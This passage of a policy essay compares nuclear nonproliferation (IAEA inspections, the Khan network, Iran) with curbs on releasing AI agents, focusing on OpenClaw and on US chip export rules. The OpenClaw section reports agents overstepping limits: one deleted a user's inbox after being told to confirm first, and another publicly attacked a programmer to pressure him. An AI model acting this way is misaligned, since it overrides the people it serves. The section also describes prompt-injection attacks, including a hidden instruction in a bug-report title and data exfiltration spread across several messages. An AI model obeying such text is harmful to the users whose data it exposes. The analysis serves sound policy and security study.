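Iraq was a treaty member in good standing when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After its defeat the following year, inspectors discovered that it had spent years on a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared there but had no routine right to enter the other buildings.

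In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy called the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state may accept or decline. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories test the cloths for specks of enriched uranium too small to see. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

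The older checks were meant to show that a state's declaration was correct, and the protocol helps inspectors judge whether it is also complete, which is much harder. Cloth samples exposed undeclared enrichment work in Iran in 2003, but inspectors knew where to take them partly because an Iranian exile group had publicly identified the plant at Natanz the year before. The IAEA had known nothing about the reactor Syria was building in the desert when Israel bombed it in 2007. Sampling also can't detect a workshop that has never held uranium or a bomb design stored on a computer.

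Nuclear inspectors do at least have a physical substance to count. Copying an AI model leaves nothing missing from the original store.

### Why materials are the bottleneck

The United States spent more than four-fifths of the money for its first atomic bombs on making the explosive material. The uranium bomb's design was simple enough that the Americans dropped one on Hiroshima without testing it first. A government that wants a bomb today still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither exists in nature in useful amounts.

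About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel, which is 5 per cent uranium-235, removes about 860 of the other atoms. Enriching the uranium to 60 per cent means removing roughly 128 more, and reaching the 90 per cent that bomb-makers prefer means removing only another four. Counting atoms simplifies the engineering, but it shows why a stock of 60 per cent uranium alarms inspectors, since most of the enrichment needed to reach 90 per cent has already been done.

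States usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, and they need thousands of them. Each centrifuge is a tube that spins about a thousand times a second and requires very strong metal and precise bearings. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding. Few companies make the equipment for either route, so supplier governments can restrict its sale, much as the United States does with advanced AI chips.

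After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers began to meet in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 member governments keep a list of items, such as reactors and centrifuges, that they export only under safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, including certain machine tools and high-strength metals. The group decides by consensus and cannot punish a member. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from one of its main rules, although India had not joined the treaty.

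Export controls depend heavily on the least careful supplier, but refusals by other governments still delay the buyer, raise its costs, and may force it to settle for worse equipment.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges. He took home the centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts, then led Pakistan's enrichment programme. From 1987 he and his associates also sold the technology abroad.

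They rarely needed to buy a complete controlled item. Their agents ordered tubes, magnets, pumps and metal from firms in Europe, Asia and Africa, often in forms just outside the control lists, and named innocent companies as the buyers. Shipments passed through Dubai, where customs officers asked few questions. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and its owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

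Iran bought centrifuge drawings and components, and later built thousands of machines from the design. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time. Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges, and the network also supplied it with a warhead design. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the German ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found crates of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the same week.

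The three customers had different degrees of success with what they bought. Libya had money but few engineers, and it never got an enrichment plant working. Iran and North Korea had enough trained people to learn from the designs and improve them. The controls therefore protected against the technically weak buyer but only slowed the two stronger ones.

### Securing what already exists

The UN Security Council responded to the network in April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540. It requires every state, whether or not it belongs to the NPT, to outlaw trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, guard the materials and police its exports. Many states had no such laws and no officials who could recognise a centrifuge part. A committee collects reports on what each state has done and matches requests for help with offers. It cannot impose penalties, and progress is uneven.

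The largest effort at this kind of capacity building had begun earlier. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had more than 3,000 long-range nuclear warheads on their territory, and Russia could barely pay the guards at its own stores. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend $400 million on the problem in the first year. American money paid for fences, locks, safer railway wagons and work for unemployed weapons scientists. By the end of 1996, all the warheads from the other three countries were back in Russia.

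In 1994 an American team packed up about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected warehouse in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Russia also diluted 500 tonnes of its own bomb uranium, enough for 20,000 weapons at 25 kg each, and sold it to American power companies as fuel.

The programme resembled the campaign against smallpox. Nobody in charge of the stores wanted the material stolen, and rich countries could supply what the stores lacked. The programme is the clearest support for Barrett's decision to classify the guarding of materials as a weakest-link problem. A terrorist group needs only one poorly guarded warehouse, and better locks in Tennessee would not have protected the one in Kazakhstan. The work also depended on the host country's goodwill. Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the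 United States.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had made six uranium bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to dismantle them. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. Because the government wanted them to succeed, inspectors could then work through years of records from the enrichment plant to check that no uranium was missing.

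South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons after its reasons for having them had gone. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some historians think white leaders also did not want to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Inspections and penalties do not explain the decision very well.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It told them it had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium once, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. Monitoring had worked, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 the United States persuaded it to freeze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors less suited to making bombs. That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials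 accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The Security Council imposed increasingly heavy sanctions after the tests, but they had little effect on the weapons program. North Korea's leaders seem to believe the bomb keeps them in power, so they are like the state whose choice a penalty of 17 could not change. Their artillery can also hit Seoul, South Korea's capital, so a military strike would have risked a terrible war even before they had a bomb.

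### Iran since the 2015 agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accept unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that President Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018. Iran kept its commitments at first, then resumed the prohibited work. A penalty encourages restraint only if countries can avoid it by holding back, but Iran had met the terms and was sanctioned anyway.

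The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. On 12 June Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined.

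The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also left the inspectors knowing much less than before. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the board then passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and that Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

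A second war began on 28 February 2026 and further damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, American and Iranian negotiators reached an interim deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would suspend sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Within a month, Trump declared the deal terminated. DeCamp (2026), in *Majority of Iranian MPs Say Trump’s ‘Termination’ of MoU Shows…*, reports that 180 of Iran's 290 members of parliament took this as proof that negotiation was useless. By November, the two governments were quietly talking again (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

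Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they visited only the Bushehr power station in the most recent quarter, and that nobody outside Iran can say what has become of the uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, but it also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allow (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran remains a member of the treaty, though on 23 November the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) quoted a senior member of parliament as saying that several bills on withdrawal were ready and awaited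 a decision by the authorities.

Force has clearly reduced what Iran can make. It is harder to judge whether force has made a bomb less likely, because it may also have made Iran's leaders more determined to get one. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the secret programme that inspectors found there in 1991 developed mostly after Israel bombed the country's reactor in 1981.

### The 2026 review conference

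Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to one line in an eight-page draft. The line stated that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on inspected Iranian facilities.

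The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision. He then sought a modest agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The draft had already lost a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear states did cooperate to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals.

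Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, and inspections do not depend on a conference document. The failure damages members' confidence that they will respond together to violations, which matters a good deal because no outsider enforces the agreement. The next conference is due in 2031.

### Whether one defector ruins the good

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but a state capable of building them can still prevent some harm by not becoming the tenth. Nonproliferation is therefore not strictly a weakest-link good. If it were, the first additional state to acquire the weapons would have reduced the value of nonproliferation to zero, and no other country would have had any reason to hold back. Most did hold back, though President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb in the 1970s.

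Each new nuclear state may do more harm than the one before. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war. A tenth would add nine pairs, whereas the third added only two. Many of these pairs have no quarrel, so counting pairs overstates the danger, but every defection still increases it.

Nonproliferation is closer to a weaker-link good than a weakest-link one. The least restrained state matters most, since it is the most likely to use its weapons or help others get them. North Korea, for example, helped Syria with the reactor that Israel bombed. But the restraint of other states still counts, and much of the damage from a defection is regional. Pakistan sought the bomb because of India. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built one, while Brazil had no reason to copy North Korea.

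The release of an AI agent might come closer than nuclear proliferation to the strict form of a weakest-link problem. North Korea's bombs remain in the country, under the control of leaders who must expect retaliation if they use one. Some writers would like to extend this form of deterrence to AI. A developer that published a dangerous agent would give copies to people it could neither identify nor control, so the first defection could do a far larger share of the total harm.

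### Treaty, protection or fear

Many scholars doubt that the treaty is the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. The countries that most wanted the bomb stayed outside the treaty, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued one as members. Taiwan joined at the start but continued secret weapons work until 1988, when the United States made it shut down its reactor. These scholars argue that most states hold back because they do not need the bomb, because an ally protects them, or because they fear how a rival or a superpower would respond if they tried to get one. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with a guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, although Britain and France acquired them despite having one.

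Fear and protection do not explain every case. Egypt has fought several wars with Israel and has no nuclear ally, yet it has no bomb. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s without belonging to an alliance, though it may have counted on American help in a crisis. Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, argues that social forces also influence how governments value nuclear weapons, so a state that might once have wanted a bomb for prestige can come to see it as shameful. Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, points to bargaining. More than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have them, and rivals often have reason to offer capable states concessions in return for not building them.

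The treaty's effect is hard to isolate statistically, because states that never wanted the bomb were the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how willing each state was to join such treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes. The correction depends on how accurately they estimated what governments privately intended, but the result is evidence that the treaty had some effect.

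The explanations also overlap. The United States pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty in 1975 while using the alliance to stop its weapons programme, so South Korea's treaty commitment came together with American protection. Inspections can also reduce fear. Argentina and Brazil, rivals that had enrichment plants and had recently been under military rule, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other. Neither had a nuclear ally, but each could now see that the other was not building a bomb.

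A security guarantee protects a state only if the guarantor is willing to act on it. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil after Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, though not to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have often cited Libya when explaining why they will not disarm.

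## OpenClaw, an autonomous agent released by one developer

OpenClaw took far fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon, which requires a reactor or thousands of centrifuges. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, made the prototype in about an hour, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*. It was a script that passed messages between WhatsApp and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Steinberger published the project in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It grew into an agent that runs on its user's computer, acts without waiting for instructions, and can read files, send email, run programs and spend money.

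The developer needed nobody's permission to release OpenClaw, and within four months some of the world's largest technology companies were offering their own versions. OpenClaw is the closest thing so far to a real test of the weakest-link claim about release, although it is much less capable than the agents that worry researchers.

### From a hobby to a foundation

Few people noticed the project until a post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to it in late January 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports two million visitors within a few days. Steinberger changed the project's name twice that same week, first from Clawdbot to Moltbot, because Anthropic thought the original sounded too much like Claude, and then to OpenClaw.

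OpenClaw's code is on GitHub, where people can "star" a project to bookmark it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the project had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors in mid-February. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, and other developers had made 47,700 copies of the code to work on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

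The number of users is much less certain. The Next Web reported more than 135,000 running copies in early April, but this seems to include only copies visible from the internet. In a July blog post, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million "new claws" a week. That figure probably counts downloads, many of them automatic, since 4.5 million new users a week would add up to 234 million in a year.

Much of the early publicity came from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January. He had an OpenClaw agent build it and wrote none of the code himself. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reports that in less than a week Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents and 100,000 messages, or about one message for every fifteen agents. Users had told their agents to sign up, and some users were promoting their own apps. Some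 agents founded a religion, and Elon Musk saw the beginnings of the "singularity". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thought the posts were probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a person had chosen.

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote on his personal site, steipete.me, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. The foundation, an American non-profit, launched in July with paid staff and donors including OpenAI and the University of Michigan. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Steinberger still makes the main decisions while running a team at OpenAI. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August with a simpler installation (InfoQ, 2026, *OpenClaw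 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*). Users still have to turn on the "sandbox" that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

### The parts, and who can withdraw them

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects a chat app and the user's computer to an AI model, which is not part of OpenClaw. If a user asks the agent over WhatsApp to check in for a flight, the gateway sends the model the request and its saved notes about the user. The model replies with an action, such as opening the airline's website. The gateway carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one, and this repeats until the user has a boarding pass. The agent can also act unprompted, because a file called HEARTBEAT sets when it checks its apps. Both the user and the agent can edit that file.

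By default, the agent can open anything that the person who installed it can open, according to *Case Study* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Users can also add "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks. Many come from ClawHub, a public directory that anyone can contribute to.

| Part | What it does | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Links the user, the model and the computer | Nobody, because the licence lets anyone copy it |
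| Model on a company's servers, such as Claude or GPT | Chooses each action | The company |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Chooses each action, usually less well | Nobody |
| Permissions | Open files, accounts and programs to the agent | The user |
| Skills | Explain how to do particular tasks | ClawHub, but only the copies on its own site |

Most of this was public before November 2025. Anyone could download open-weight models, the command-line programs that most skills rely on, and earlier open-source agents such as Auto-GPT. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could do many of the same tasks. Steinberger's contribution was to combine the parts in a form people enjoyed using, with very few restrictions. "The only rule is that it has no rules," the security executive Ben Seri told Goldman in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026).

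Steinberger released the agent software, but an agent that runs on Claude is not fully released, because Anthropic can still cut it off.

The agent's autonomy also depends on the user. Users can require OpenClaw to get their approval before it runs a command, but according to a post on OpenClaw's blog, the requests come faster than anyone can read them, so people switch them off after a few minutes. Switching them off moves the agent from level 4 to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale.

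### Harms and weaknesses

Some agents did things nobody had asked for. In February Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Another user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it gained access to iMessage, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). A student who had told his agent to explore websites for agents later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. Willison (2026) described an agent that publicly attacked a programmer's reputation to pressure the programmer into accepting its code, though outsiders can rarely tell how much an owner has steered such an agent.

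Human attackers caused the incidents that reached the most machines. On 28 January an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and an AI model that sorted the reports followed it. The attacker then exploited further flaws to add OpenClaw to an official Cline update, which installed it with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Attackers also distributed malicious skills through ClawHub, where the firm Koi Security found 341 on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some of these hid software for stealing data from Apple computers.

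The Cline attack began with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. An attacker can steal data this way when an agent has access to private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a means of sending messages out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta." An assistant that handles email has all three. IMDA adds that an attacker can spread the instructions over time. One message might suggest gathering financial data in one place, and a later one backing up such collections to an outside server. Each message looks harmless, but an agent that remembers both will send the data out.

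Counts of OpenClaw's security flaws vary by source. IMDA cites a public database that listed more than 400 by late April, including over 100 rated high severity and over 10 rated critical. Steinberger reported on OpenClaw's blog that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. Its maintainers published 535 of them and rejected 746 as invalid. They published only 14 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Many alarming reports were therefore wrong, but more than 500 accepted reports in under four months is still a lot for software with this much access.

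Steinberger also disputes *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and recorded serious failures. He objects that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and given the agents very broad access. This is a fair complaint about headlines that presented the results as normal behaviour, but the project's own account of approval requests suggests that many ordinary users turn safeguards off too.

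### Limits and subsidies

In March 2026, Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to unnamed sources cited by The Star. The sources said that some notices only required prior approval, while others banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones connected to the company's network. One source said the ban covered the families of military personnel.

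Local governments were meanwhile offering people money to use it. According to Caixin Global (2026), Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan on 7 March that offered up to 2 million yuan for a project and up to 10 million in seed funding. A district of Wuxi followed two days later with up to 5 million, according to the same report. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counts six districts with such drafts within a single week. Shenzhen's government also installed an agent known as "Government Lobster" on its external network, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

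The two policies conflict less than they appear to, because the central authorities wanted OpenClaw kept away from sensitive data, while the districts wanted new companies. National guidance of 22 March took the same cautious approach for other users, advising them to run the agent on a separate device, without administrator rights or private data (CGTN, 2026). Later measures covered agents in general. In June, China issued a national standard that gives agents digital identities (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In July, an industry association released a voluntary pact on agents and personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

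Singapore's guidance of 14 May is voluntary and more detailed. IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, and requiring human approval for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. The approval step should be in a separate system, because an agent may lose or bypass an instruction in its prompt. The off-switch should be out of the agent's reach for the same reason. This would have helped Yue, whose only safeguard was an instruction to the agent.

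Private employers had their own reasons to be cautious, and Seri expected them to adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than hobbyists did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

Neither China nor Singapore tried to stop people from downloading the software. Their rules made using it safer for people who followed them. That is useful only if an agent mostly endangers the people who run it.

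### Model companies as a point of control

Most OpenClaw users rely on models run by outside companies, which can restrict the agent without changing its code, and two have done so. In February Google cut off people using OpenClaw through its coding product, Antigravity. VentureBeat reports that Google blamed a surge in use that had degraded the service for other customers. Google restored the accounts on 27 February but listed OpenClaw among the tools that customers may not use with an Antigravity login, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Google's models by paying for each use.

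Anthropic followed on 4 April. Until then, subscribers could run OpenClaw on a flat-rate plan that cost up to $200 a month. The Next Web estimated that an agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at Anthropic's ordinary prices. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source. But VentureBeat points out that Anthropic still let people use OpenClaw if they paid for the amount they used. In May, Anthropic announced a monthly credit for outside agents. It paused that plan on 15 June and said that third-party apps would still draw on ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

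Both companies acted for commercial reasons, and both were at least aware of a new rival, since Steinberger had just joined OpenAI. Still, they showed that a model company can within days change what thousands of agents can do, and no government managed anything comparable.

This control also depends on the least strict company, because a user whom Anthropic turns away can switch to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company by changing a setting. Suppose five companies have models good enough to run a dangerous agent, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to serve it. If they decide independently, the chance that the agent is blocked is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. One open-weight model of the same quality would reduce that chance to zero. Refusals by some companies can still help if the remaining models are worse or more expensive, so this is closer to a weaker-link problem than a weakest-link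 one.

### The developers' case for release

Steinberger's main argument is that public code gets safer faster because outsiders can find its flaws and help fix them. Some evidence supports this. Nvidia, Tencent and Microsoft all contributed to the project's security work, and he says the number of incoming reports has fallen sharply. Openness also has drawbacks. Maintainers with day jobs had to read hundreds of worthless reports, and attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who has not updated.

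The foundation also argues that a personal agent should answer to its owner, not to a company. This addresses the danger, raised earlier, that withholding agents would leave the strongest ones with a few firms. Openness also brought new people into the project. The maintainers told GitHub that many of the first-time contributors whose code they accepted were not software developers but had a particular problem to solve.

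Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman it was good that hobbyists were trying such agents before companies did, because everyone would learn how the agents fail. This may be the best reason to welcome the release. Yue's deleted email, for example, was a lesson that did little harm. But the argument works only while mistakes remain this minor, so it supports releasing weak agents early and gives little reason to release strong ones.

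The foundation calls OpenClaw "a public good that benefits all of us". In economic terms it is a best-shot public good, because one developer's effort supplied it to the whole world. If the agent had been dangerous enough, the same release would have destroyed a weakest-link good, the safety that depends on every developer holding back. A developer who is excited about the benefit may easily underrate the danger, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises.

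### Did one release settle the outcome for everyone?

The strict weakest-link claim assumes that many actors can release a dangerous agent. OpenClaw is good evidence that they can, at least for agent software.

Steinberger's decision to release OpenClaw also led other companies to stop holding back. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-March, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or something derived from it. They behaved like the players in weakest-link experiments who match the lowest contribution in their group. Many of the parts were already available, so someone else would probably have published a similar agent before long, and Steinberger may only have made the change happen some months earlier.

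The release was only partly irreversible. Nobody could recall the 47,700 copies of the code, but the maintainers could fix flaws for anyone who installed updates, and the model companies could withdraw their models.

The assumption that one release is enough for global harm did not hold for OpenClaw. People lost email and passwords, and some lost control of their computers, but the damage was largely confined to the machines and accounts involved. The total harm therefore depended on how many agents were running. If 100,000 agents each did $50 of damage a year, the total would be $5 million, and halving the number of agents would halve it. Keeping OpenClaw off a bank's computers protected the bank even though many other computers were running the agent. China's limits on its banks would have been pointless if safety had depended entirely on the least careful user.

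One reading is that release becomes a weakest-link problem only above some level of capability. Below that level, each extra copy does a little more harm, while above it a single copy could do worldwide damage, so the first release would matter far more than the rest. This reading fits the evidence well, but nobody knows where that level is. In the Vienna experiment, weakest-link groups nearly always failed when they were very uncertain about their target and could not make pledges. A run of harmless releases could also persuade developers that the next one will be harmless.

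The usual reply is that OpenClaw's danger can change, because it runs on whatever model its user picks. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* attributes OpenClaw's ability to get things done to much better models that make far fewer errors. By Aguirre's arithmetic, an agent that is 97 per cent reliable at each step would complete a hundred-step task without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time, while one that is 99.9 per cent reliable would do so about 90 per cent of the time. A user could get that entire improvement by switching models, with no change to OpenClaw's code. By publishing that code, Steinberger therefore also gave users the more capable agents that OpenClaw will become as models improve.

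The reply is right about the danger, but that does not mean the developer should have kept the code private. Anyone who had a dangerous model could quickly write a replacement for OpenClaw, so withholding the agent software would cause very little delay. The model is much harder to make. While the most capable models stay on company servers, the companies can shut off every agent that depends on them, but open-weight models are only months behind.

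## Controls on AI chips and the spread of open weights

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and governments can restrict who gets them. These compute controls work even on developers that nobody can persuade to hold back, because a developer without the chips to train or run a highly autonomous agent cannot release one.

Controls also make cooperation easier among the actors that remain. In the earlier example, twenty actors, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of releasing an agent, had an 82 per cent chance of a year without a release. Five such actors would have a 95 per cent chance. A developer also needs less confidence in each rival when there are fewer of them. In the assurance game, a developer with nineteen rivals would hold back only if each were about 95 per cent reliable, but with four rivals, 80 per cent would be enough.

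Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium, which governments learned to track and ration. They argue that all states have an interest in keeping chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect export rules to keep a superpower from building advanced AI, so they propose a threat of sabotage for the great powers. American chip policy is more ambitious because its main target is China.

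### Where the supply chain narrows

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, but TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other firms then mount the chips in servers, and data centres link thousands of servers together.

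A handful of governments can therefore restrict the whole supply. The United States extends its reach by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, widened this approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

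The bottlenecks also have little spare capacity. IFP, an American think tank, reports that TSMC and the big memory makers had far more orders in 2026 than they could fill, and that some customers offered double the usual price. A chip made for a Chinese buyer therefore generally means one fewer for somebody else. IFP estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

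China is trying to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the figure could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei would still make more chips each year, but Nvidia's output is growing much faster.

### The American rules in December 2026

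The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and has changed its policy several times since. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it.

A year later, the government relaxed its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip released in 2024. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application to sell such chips to China individually, instead of refusing by default as before. The revision caps shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

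*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries of H200 chips to China were still negligible and that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

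The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS already required a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to Malaysia, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. Sellers also need a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the shipment.

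"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, explains the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is then

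12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny compared with a leading company's data centres, but still useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. A customer renting that many H100s could repeat the run in about five months.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but the same chips could train a language model at night, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

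Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights. None of these rules restrain American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can afford and publish the models they train. The rules therefore cover only some of the possible weak links in preventing a dangerous release.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary enormously because there are no public records of the trade. Researchers often count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

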